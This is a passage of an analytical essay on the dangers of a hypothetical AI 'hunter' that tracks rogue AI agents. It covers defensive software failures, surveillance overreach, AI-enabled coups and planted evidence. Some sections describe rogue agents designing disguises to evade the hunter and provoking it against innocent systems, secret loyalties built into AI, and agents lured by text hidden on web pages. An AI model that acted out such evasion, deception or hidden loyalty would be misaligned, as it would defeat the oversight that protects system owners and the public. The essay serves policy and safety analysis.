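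Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy's network had been unusable. That is probably somewhat high, since the network had almost 97,000 users and the Navy's own figure was 50,000 PCs. His conclusion is also a little too broad, because a more careful designer could have made Welchia search slowly enough to avoid flooding networks. But a slower worm would have taken longer to find Blaster, and Vermeer expects the same conflict between restraint and effectiveness in a hunter.

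The case also shows that being too careful can do harm. The Navy had spent about a month testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. The captain said he wished the Navy had acted two days sooner.

### McAfee and the missing Windows file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that wrongly flagged a Windows file as a virus. The file, svchost.exe, starts many of the background services that Windows needs, including networking. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file. Many of the computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

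This was a true autoimmune failure, because the software responded to a virus as designed but had the wrong target. McAfee later admitted that its tests before release had not included Windows XP Service Pack 3 combined with the affected version of its product. In negative selection terms, the sample of normal files was missing one of the most common configurations in the world.

McAfee estimated that the update affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers. Even so, the Associated Press reported that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school crashed, and that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed planned operations and turned away emergency patients who were not seriously injured.

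McAfee withdrew the update within hours, which protected computers that had not yet installed it but did not repair those that had. Computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians often had to go from desk to desk and restore the missing file by hand.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much larger, but it was not a case of mistaken identity. The company's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which lets it see and stop almost anything. A serious fault in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program that fails usually closes without affecting the rest.

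CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques. According to the company's analysis, the software expected 20 pieces of information, but a new file required it to check a 21st. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker also had a bug. Earlier files had not caused a crash because they allowed any value in the 21st place.

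CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft said that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some companies had stored on computers that were down too. CrowdStrike said about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online after ten days.

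A hunter could fail in the same way even if it judged every target correctly, because a fault could make it break machines it had classified as innocent. Every estimate of how often it would accuse innocent systems leaves out this harm.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Piracy Shield can cause harm without access to anyone's computer. The Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, began using the system in February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live sport. Rights holders submit the internet addresses they believe pirates are using, and Italian internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, without a judge first reviewing each request. The deadline is short because blocking a stream after a football match ends is useless to the company that paid for the rights.

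Thousands of websites may share one address. On 24 February 2024, Piracy Shield blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, and cut Italian users off from lawful sites for several hours. On 19 October 2024, internet providers acting on a request blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, because somebody had mistaken it for a pirate service. People in Italy lost access to their own files.

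Such a block can take longer to undo than to impose. The owner of a blocked site can complain to AGCOM, but first has to find out why Italian visitors have disappeared. A small business abroad might mistake the loss for an ordinary drop in demand.

Raffaele Sommese of the University of Twente and colleagues reported in 2025 that the blocks had harmed hundreds of legitimate websites, while illegal streamers kept evading them by moving to new addresses. Some blocks also left addresses unusable for later customers, so a rights holder's accusation could be correct when made but become false once the address changed hands. A hunter that blocked addresses at cloud providers would have the same problem, because providers routinely reassign departing customers' addresses.

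People name the targets for Piracy Shield, so it offers little evidence of how accurately an AI would choose them. But it shows that a strict deadline can leave no time to check who else uses a target.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week. Officials and security experts suggested that the rush to install security patches was partly responsible. *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI* (Croucher, 2026) went further, describing a wave of "patch-driven outages" across government and business. The table compares this claim with the causes that companies and officials gave.

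| Date | Outage | Stated cause | Evidence that a security patch was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, for nearly 24 hours | A defect in gateway servers, introduced by a July update | Unclear, because Microsoft did not say what the update was for |
| 13 November | US air traffic, with a ground stop of more than four hours | Excessive data traffic during the replacement of a router | None in the official explanation |
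| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments and online accounts | A software bug affecting internal hardware | No confirmation from the bank |
| 17 November | Apple services, including the App Store | An internal update | Unclear, because an update need not be a security patch |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance | A senior official blamed patching |

The connection is clearest in the NSA case. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patches installed after a warning about PHP, a language used to run websites, had kept some systems from restarting properly, including at the NSA. Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports his remarks, but it appears to rework an Associated Press story, so the account deserves some caution.

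Clayton also told a congressional committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because if many organisations rush to install more patches, different patches can break different systems in the same week without a single direct cause. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* also reported that authorities and companies had not established a common cause.

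Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited by The Business Times. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the company A Security, said that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Patching could plausibly have contributed to some of the outages, but it does not explain the air traffic failure, which CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes to a routine router replacement. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day.

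Accounts of the Microsoft outage differ on its scale. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) says it affected about 80 per cent of Microsoft 365 customers, while Protos says that over 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding. Both may come from the same figure, but the share of servers that failed can differ from the share of customers who lost service.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft said the bug from the July update appeared only when the system came under heavier load than in the original tests. A hunter might likewise run for months without trouble and then fail during a large outbreak, when it first had to examine and stop so many systems at once. Those months without trouble would be weak evidence that it was safe to use in an emergency.

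The November failures are better evidence about the risks of changing widely used systems than about defenders attacking the wrong target. None of the official explanations describes such an attack, and Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or agents.

### What made the errors large

Deep access allowed small faults to disable whole computers. McAfee's software had authority over system files, so it could remove one that Windows needed. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, so it could stop Windows. A defender can also cause widespread damage if it controls something that many others depend on. Piracy Shield does not act on servers directly, but a provider that blocks a shared address can make thousands of sites unreachable.

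Each fault spread widely because many computers ran the same software. CrowdStrike's customers ran different businesses on different computers, but their Windows machines all received the same faulty file. Their Mac and Linux machines kept working. The crashes hit a small share of the world's computers but disrupted people who had never used CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up once its computers were working again. This supports the earlier point that 100,000 simultaneous shutdowns can do far more than 100,000 times the harm of one.

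Speed gave people little time to notice a mistake. If CrowdStrike's crashes had been spread evenly over the 78 minutes, the file would have stopped about 109,000 computers a minute. Cloudflare had a similar failure. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to a database doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots, the automated programs that visit websites. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine on its network, where it exceeded a size limit and caused the software that directs traffic to fail.

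On 5 December, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes after rushing out a change to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the company had released new software gradually but sent configuration changes, such as updates to its bot detection, everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had also treated its small detection files less cautiously than new versions of its software. Both companies had a reason to hurry, because attackers can strike before a gradual release is finished. A hunter's operators would feel the same pressure whenever they learned how to recognise a new rogue agent.

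A faulty update can cause a long outage even if it is corrected quickly, because the affected machines may be slow to repair. CrowdStrike corrected its file in little more than an hour, but customers needed days to repair their machines. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million machines by hand would take about 2.1 million hours. The real total was probably lower because some machines recovered after several restarts. Cloudflare got most of its traffic flowing again after about three hours because the affected machines were its own and could still accept an earlier version of its faulty file.

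Repair would be even harder if the mistake came from a hunter that entered machines without consent. CrowdStrike's customers knew whose software they had installed and could follow the company's published instructions. The owner of a machine that a hunter had secretly entered might not know why it had stopped working or whom to call. If the hunter had also cut the machine's network connection to contain a suspected agent, a fix could no longer reach the machine over the network.

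In the Cloudflare case, staff first suspected a huge attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. It did so because the system produced a new file every five minutes, and some of the files were good. A hunter could similarly misdiagnose damage it had caused itself. If it took the failing systems as signs of a stronger rogue agent, it might shut down more of them, then treat those failures as further evidence of an attack. In the immune system, regulatory T cells help calm the response once an infection has been eliminated. A hunter would need a comparable check that did not depend on its own reading of the damage.

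These conditions would be hard to remove from a global hunter, because Vermeer's scenario requires most of them. The hunter must enter many kinds of machines and stay on them, and it must act before the rogue agent can copy itself. It could use different models on different machines, but maintaining many independent hunters would cost more and give operators more software to secure.

The famous failures are a biased sample, so they don't show that trusted defenders usually do more harm than good. Antivirus companies have sent out huge numbers of updates without paralysing hospitals, and nobody counts the attacks those updates prevented. But much of the defenders' reliability comes from constant practice on real threats. A global hunter would have few real outbreaks to learn from, and each might involve a different kind of agent.

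### Where the comparison with the body fails

The cells of a body live or die together, so the body can sacrifice some of them without treating anyone unfairly. Killer T cells destroy infected cells, and a person can survive without a spleen. Computers, however, belong to owners with separate interests. If a hunter wipes a clinic's server to protect a bank in another country, the clinic's patients are harmed for the bank's benefit. The clinic could reasonably ask who made that choice, whether it could have refused, and who will pay. Biology can't help answer these questions because they don't arise among the organs of one body.

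Another difference, as Forrest and colleagues point out, is that an immune system has no need to protect secrets or privacy. A hunter that inspects a clinic's server may read patient records even if it correctly decides to leave the server alone. The immune comparison therefore leaves out the harm done by accurate surveillance.

The immune system also has no central authority directing its response, which emerges from local interactions between cells. This makes it hard to disable with a single blow, and it means that nobody can order it to attack a healthy organ for private gain. A hunter could have distributed parts too, but somebody would still choose its targets, update its software and decide when it should stop. Its attack on an innocent system might therefore be deliberate, unlike an autoimmune disease, which is always an accident.

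Humanity can survive serious immune failures because each person has a separate immune system. A mutation that kills one child leaves everyone else's defences intact. A single AI hunter with access to computers everywhere would be more like one immune system shared by the whole species, so a fatal fault could affect everyone before anyone had learned from it.

A capable rogue agent could also plan its deception, which microbes and tumours cannot do. Microbes have evolved features that resemble human cells, and some tumours attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, which protect them from attack, but these defences arise through random changes, most of which fail. A rogue agent could read what the hunter's designers had published, test disguises on its own copies and change its behaviour within minutes. It could also work out which innocent systems the hunter was most likely to attack,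 and try to provoke it into attacking them.

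## Who would control these powers, and how far could they spread?

Whoever controlled a hunter could also use it to attack innocent systems on purpose, without redesigning it. A search for hidden activity can find people as well as AI agents, and an order to freeze an account works no matter who owns the account.

### Finding people instead of agents

Suppose an official wants to leak documents about a corrupt contract to a newspaper. She opens an email account under a false name, connects at night through a service that hides her location, and sends a large encrypted file to an address she has never contacted. A hunter searching for an agent that uses a false name and copies itself overnight would look for much the same pattern. If the hunter's operator limited the search to files that reached the newspaper, the search might identify only her.

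Investigators have found a journalist's source with much less. The US Justice Department secretly obtained two months of 2012 call records for more than 20 telephone lines used by the Associated Press, which had reported on a foiled bomb plot. The records contained no conversations, but the department said they led it to a former FBI agent, who pleaded guilty in 2013. The department had to demand those records from telephone companies, whereas the operator of a hunter that already held such records could search them without asking anyone.

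A hunter would expose business secrets in the same way. To look for a capable agent hiding in a data centre, it would need figures on processor use. Those figures can also show when an AI company starts a large training run, roughly how many chips it uses and when it finishes. An investor or a competitor would pay a great deal for that information.

The power to freeze bank accounts can be extended to new groups of people. In February 2022, Canada's government declared an emergency over protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved without waiting for a court order. The banks already had the technology and needed only the new names, and they froze more than 200 accounts. In 2024, long after the accounts had been unfrozen, a Federal Court judge ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable.

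### Four possible operators

The operator would choose the hunter's targets and estimate how much harm a missed agent would do. That estimate largely determines how many innocent systems the hunter stops. The table compares four possible operators.

| Operator | What it could gain | What it could reach by itself | Who might restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Intelligence on other governments and on opponents at home | Companies under its own law, and whatever its agencies can hack abroad | Courts, legislators and the press, if they find out |
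| A company | Knowledge of rivals' plans, and customers for its security products | Its own data centres and its customers' systems | Regulators, and customers who can leave |
| A group of companies | Influence over which newcomers and open models may run | The members' systems | Members that disagree, and competition authorities |
| An international body | Authority over its members, especially for whichever of them dominates it | Only what member states allow | Member states, by withholding access or money |

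A state running a hunter would have the widest reach and probably the most to gain. If its hunter searched a foreign ministry's servers for rogue agents, it could read the ministry's files, and the ministry could not be sure what the hunter had copied. Other governments would have good reason to treat the hunter as a spying tool even if its operators were honest, and some would build their own. Rival hunters might then mistake each other for rogue agents, since both would enter machines without permission.

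A company's interests would be mainly commercial. Croucher notes that Google promoted its own AI defence service in the November 2026 announcement that it had found a fully automated AI attacker. That is ordinary marketing, but a company that ran a hunter would also decide which of its competitors' agents were dangerous.

Courts have already lent companies similar powers. In June 2014 a US judge gave Microsoft control of more than 20 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a much smaller company, because criminals were using them to run malicious software. Microsoft obtained the order without No-IP being notified. The seizure also cut off legitimate customers, millions of them by No-IP's count.

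A group of companies could divide control among its members. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Each member decides for itself what to remove, so one company's mistake doesn't have to spread to the others. A group that ran a single hunter would lose this advantage. Its members might also be too quick to agree that a newcomer's cheap agents, or models anyone can download, were unsafe.

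An international body would look less like a tool of one country or company, but it would need its members' consent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for joint AI projects. Both are good evidence that countries can build expensive technology together, but neither has had to enter computers in a country that objected, as a global hunter might have to.

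Governments have been slow to agree on much milder measures. Croucher reports that the new UN Convention against Cybercrime has more than 90 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

A few cloud companies already hold much of this power. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received roughly 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Each can see its customers' payments and processor use, and can stop any machine it rents out. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, with about a day's notice. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove threats of violence. Parler was offline for about a month.

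A hunter would therefore build partly on existing powers, which might be enough against an agent that needs a large data centre. However, Parler was able to return by finding another host. If a hunter had access to every provider, a banned customer would have nowhere to go. The hunter would need this power to deny a rogue agent a refuge, so its operators could hardly give it up.

### Fewer people who could refuse

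Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Leaders who tried this have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems could do these people's work, leaders would no longer need their consent.

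Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, which would corrupt the hunter's aims. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and planning.

The argument fits a hunter well in one respect. To silence an opposition party today, a government might need a bank to freeze its account, a cloud company to take down its website and an email provider to reveal its supporters. Employees at each company could object, delay or call a reporter. A hunter with working credentials for all three would bypass those employees, along with any government staff who would have drafted the orders.

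Suppose a plan needs 500 people to cooperate, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. If an AI hunter reduced the number of people needed to ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

Real employees are less of a safeguard than this calculation implies, so replacing them with AI would remove less protection. Agencies choose staff they consider loyal and show each of them only part of the work. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk for more than a decade before Snowden, then a contractor, leaked a court order that proved it. Still, replacing staff with AI could remove the people in a position to leak such evidence.

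A hunter couldn't carry out a coup by itself. It could locate a judge, cut off her phone and freeze her savings, but it couldn't arrest her or occupy a television station. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about much more capable AI that could also replace soldiers and officials. Their argument therefore applies best to a hunter run by a government that already controls the police and wants to stay in power. The hunter would locate people and cut off their phones and money, which is the work that now depends most on outside companies.

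They also recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A hunter trained this way might refuse more consistently than a frightened employee. But the people who control the hunter might be able to retrain it, so somebody else would have to be able to stop them.

### A wider meaning of "rogue"

A hunter's operators could extend its reach by changing the definition of its target, without changing its software. Suppose a government counts an agent as rogue when either its developer or its operator has lost control of it, not only when both have. Every agent built on an openly released model would then qualify, because the developer loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. Hugging Face used such a model to investigate the July attack against it, so a hunter applying the broader definition could have deleted the company's own investigative tool.

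Officials might also extend the term "rogue" to unlicensed models, because nobody has tested them, or to foreign models, because they could contain secret loyalties. Both concerns are real, but acting on them together could make the hunter an enforcer for the few domestic companies that hold licences. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) similarly warns that licensing and limits on open models could give a few laboratories excessive power, even though he takes the risk from rogue AI very seriously.

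A wider definition would also make the hunter look more accurate. In the earlier example, the hunter marked 990 rogue agents and 99,999 innocent workloads. Suppose a million of the innocent workloads it examined use open models, and the operator redefines these as rogue. If the hunter catches 99 per cent of them, its official precision rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But it still catches only 990 of the original rogue agents, which now make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the marked workloads.

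The NSA's telephone programme depended on a similarly stretched definition. US law allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because it could not tell in advance which ones it would need. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret, accepted this argument from 2006, but a federal appeals court rejected it in May 2015. A hunter's operator could make the same argument about bank and cloud customers, and it would be partly true, since any of their accounts could hide an agent.

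The NSA also searched for people it had no permission to search for. Every day, an automated system compared new call records with a list of telephone numbers, which the court had allowed only for numbers with a documented link to terrorism. In January 2009, the list contained 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The software used a different list from the one the judges thought they had approved, so the searches could go beyond the court's limit without anyone widening the official definition.

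Some extensions are sensible. The companies' counter-terrorism forum first concentrated on groups on a United Nations list, which left out most white supremacist attackers. In 2021 it closed that gap by expanding its database to include material such as attackers' manifestos. A hunter's definition of a rogue agent might need similar changes as agents evolve, so freezing the first version permanently would also be unwise.

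### New uses for data already collected

Once a hunter had collected bank, cloud and network records, searching them for something else would take little extra work. A tax authority might ask it to look for undeclared income, and a police force might ask it to identify everyone who had been near a demonstration. Each request would look small compared with the original collection.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has led to this problem. It lets intelligence agencies require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. Americans who write to those foreigners also appear in the data, and the FBI can search for them by name.

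In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court described an FBI search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An analyst had said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence. A letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, reported in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, also lists protesters, journalists and members of Congress among the people affected. The groups want tighter rules and argue that AI makes it cheaper to analyse such data on a large scale.

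Congress tightened the rules in 2024, requiring approval, written reasons and records for searches about Americans. On 17 March 2026 the court issued a ruling that was still secret in late October. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that the judge objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without these steps. An analyst could start with a broad search and then narrow the results to one American. The court reportedly held that this was a search of that person and ordered changes, but it authorised another year of collection. The Justice Department was appealing.

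The FBI had claimed that more than 98 per cent of its searches followed the rules, and an inspector general's review put the figure at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that filtered searches were left out of both the audits and the official count because nobody logged them as searches. Suppose 986 of 1,000 logged searches are lawful, but analysts make another 200 unlawful ones through a filter. The official rate would still be 98.6 per cent, while the true rate would be about 82 per cent. A hunter's published error rate could mislead in the same way if it left out searches that its operator called filtering or maintenance.

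The programme's defenders have a substantial case. McDaniel reports that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Oversight also worked in part, since the court objected to the filters. But these abuses occurred in a system with judges, auditors, written rules and human analysts who can explain what they did, and a secret AI hunter would probably start with fewer of these safeguards.

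### An emergency that nobody can declare over

President George W. Bush authorised the telephone programme as an emergency measure in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, but the collection continued for almost two more years, until November 2015.

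Emergency powers sometimes end quickly. Canada withdrew its emergency declaration after nine days, once police had cleared the blockades and the streets were visibly open. A rogue-agent emergency might have no such clear end, because nobody could prove that the last copy of the agent was gone. In Gruetzemacher's scenario, a hidden program waits for the authorities to relax before it restarts the AI. Anyone who took that possibility seriously could always argue for keeping the hunter running, even when there was no sign of rogue agents.

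Surveillance can continue after the law authorizing it expires, so a fixed expiry date may be only a partial remedy. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued because the court had approved another year in March, and the law lets an approved year run to its end. Companies must therefore keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027.

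In November 2026, Clayton, the intelligence director, told Congress that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies began refusing to cooperate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, it was unsettled whether lawmakers would add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

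Section 702 is a standing power rather than an emergency one, and its lapse is some evidence that legislators can refuse to renew surveillance powers. Surveillance under it could still end in March. But if a hunter's powers expired in the same way, the hunter could keep entering machines for nine months after the law authorizing it had lapsed.

### Hobbes and the missing sheriff

The case for a powerful hunter starts from the danger of having nobody in charge. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Where no common power can restrain everyone, nobody can be sure they are safe, and even peaceful people have a reason to attack first. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign strong enough to protect them all.

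Croucher applies this reasoning to the internet, which has many laws but no authority that can enforce them everywhere. The automated attacker that Google found compared popular web software before and after each security patch, identified the flaw that the patch fixed, and wrote an attack for unpatched machines. Attackers typically exploit a newly found flaw in under 24 hours, while companies can take 30 to 60 days to repair critical ones. A small hospital has to defend itself against criminals whom its local police cannot arrest. On Hobbes's reasoning, a hunter would provide the missing enforcement and would most help those least able to protect themselves.

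Hobbes describes the hospital's predicament fairly, but his remedy has a serious drawback, because he held that subjects could not justly punish or depose their sovereign. John Locke objected later in the century that nobody would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by agreeing to be devoured by lions. A hospital that a hunter had wrongly shut down would be in a similar position to Hobbes's subjects if the hunter's operator answered to nobody.

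Hobbes thought rulers lived in a state of nature with one another, but he did not call for a sovereign over all countries. He thought their subjects could still work in safety at home. AI attacks make that safety less certain because they reach businesses directly across borders. Even so, countries can enforce some rules without a world authority. Croucher reports that police from nine countries had just seized 235 servers and 257 domains used in three malware operations. He rejects a "digital Leviathan" able to identify every user, and prefers enforceable rules among democracies, routine joint operations and faster defences.

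### Bostrom's argument for building it early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a more specific case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been harmless or had mixed effects, but a black ball would be a technology that devastates civilisation by default. In his example of "easy nukes", anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred by punishment, that would be too many for civilisation to survive.

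Bostrom argues that for this kind of technology, states would need to watch people closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, with AI analysing the recordings in real time. States would also need strong global governance, since an attack could begin in a single country that refused to watch its population.

A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning of a threat might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore suggests building the capability in advance and not using it fully until a threat appears. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. Rogue agents arguably strengthen his case, because the threat of prison cannot deter software.

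Bostrom says the strength of the argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He acknowledges that a standby system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone may later switch it on for another purpose. If that had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance over 30 years would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. If an outbreak that only a hunter could stop were equally likely each year, the chance of needing the system over 30 years would also be about 26 per cent. Nobody knows either probability, or whether the hunter would work once released.

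Critics have questioned Bostrom's premises. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. This objection is weak because Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people, and it is weaker still when applied to agents that do harm without anyone telling them to. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and points to the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

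A better objection is that rogue agents may not resemble easy nukes. If Thickstun is right about data centres, watching them would provide most of the protection with much less risk to everyone else. Bostrom himself thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures in the most dangerous fields, such as stricter customer checks by suppliers of biological materials.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

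Bengio accepts that humanity may need AI to defend itself against rogue AI, and he tries to keep any single person or government from controlling the defence. He reasons that regulation could reduce the danger, but that some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the rules. People facing a rogue AI smarter than they are would want help from an AI that is also smarter than they are.

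He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, whose rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders, so that a rogue AI could not study them.

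Each part answers a worry about a particular operator. A company's investors would want growth, and a government might use the AI against rivals or opponents. If a single democracy held the best defensive AI and then ceased to be a democracy, everyone would be in danger. In Bengio's network, the remaining countries could resist it with comparable AI. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) again treats concentrated power and loss of control as separate catastrophic risks, and reducing one by greatly increasing the other would be unwise.

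This is the most convincing of the three cases because it gives weight to the choice of operator. But giving several independent laboratories equally powerful hunters would also create more places where someone could misuse one. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of releasing its hunter wrongly. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. If three must agree, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. The real figure would be higher, because the same frightening news could lead all five to favour release at once. Reaching agreement would also take time, during which a rogue agent could spread.

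Secrecy is a harder problem because outsiders could not easily check how the laboratories defined a rogue agent or how often their systems made mistakes. Publishing everything would help agents evade the hunter, but if the laboratories published nothing, the public would have to rely on their good faith, as it did with the surveillance court's secret interpretation of "relevant".

Bengio's proposal is also mainly about developing defensive AI. The laboratories would deploy it with their members' national security agencies, which have the legal powers and foreign access that the laboratories lack. A laboratory could refuse to help an agency misuse a hunter, but it might not be able to take back a copy the agency already had.

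## What if the hunter is deceived, stolen or misaligned?

A hunter could be unsafe even with good laws and an honest operator. Somebody could feed it false evidence or steal it, or its training could leave it with aims its operator never intended. In each case, the damage would depend on the privileges the hunter already held.

### Planted evidence

In March 2013, Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus software had quarantined code their printers needed. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's research on malicious software, later told Reuters that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the harmless printer code. Microsoft's software had learned to block the altered copy, so it also blocked the original. His team eventually found thousands of good files that somebody had doctored in this way. Nobody has publicly proved who did it.

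Microsoft's software already had permission to remove files from every customer's computer and applied the same mistaken rule everywhere, so the saboteur didn't need access to any of those computers. False accusations can also spread between defenders. In 2010 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it labelled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies. Within about ten days, as many as 14 companies had done the same.

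An adversary could use a hunter in the same way, for instance by making a hospital's records system look like a rogue agent. A low false-positive rate would offer little protection against this, because the rate is an average across all innocent systems, and nobody is trying to frame most of them. A hunter that wrongly flagged only one innocent system in a million could still flag almost every system that an adversary had deliberately made to look rogue.

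Evidence of identity can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Fat Tail Daily's *Rogue AI's Day at the Zoo* (2026) describes researchers who hid an email address online in text that AI agents could read but people could not see. They received 33 emails from agents trying to answer questions about a Chinese map service. Many of the agents called themselves Claude, which is Anthropic's model, but the researchers traced them to servers owned by the Chinese company Tencent. The account is weak evidence because it comes from an investment newsletter advertising its own AI product, but the difficulty is realistic. A hunter would have blamed Anthropic if it trusted the name, or Tencent if it trusted the server's address, though Tencent rents servers to other companies and may not have run the agents.

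The bait worked because the agents acted on text they found online. A hunter would also have to read web pages, logs and messages from strangers, and an adversary could plant false clues in any of them or make direct accusations. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reports that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Such tips might help a hunter find agents it would otherwise miss, but a rogue agent could submit false ones about any other agent, under many invented names.

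People notice when vital systems fail, so these systems easily attract suspicion. After the outages of November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought "SI" could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks, and the companies and officials involved blamed ordinary faults. Nobody is known to have planted evidence in that case. But an adversary could plant a false trail during an outage, when officials might already half expect to find a rogue agent in a bank or an air traffic system.

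### Why a fast hunter is easier to deceive

Planted evidence works if nobody exposes it before the hunter acts. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each hour that somebody exposes a false trail, perhaps by phoning the hospital. A hunter that acts immediately will always be deceived. The chance of deception falls to 24 per cent if it waits four hours, and to about 6 per cent if it waits eight. But the hunter, unlike the adversary, doesn't know whether the threat is real, and a real agent could copy itself many times during the wait.

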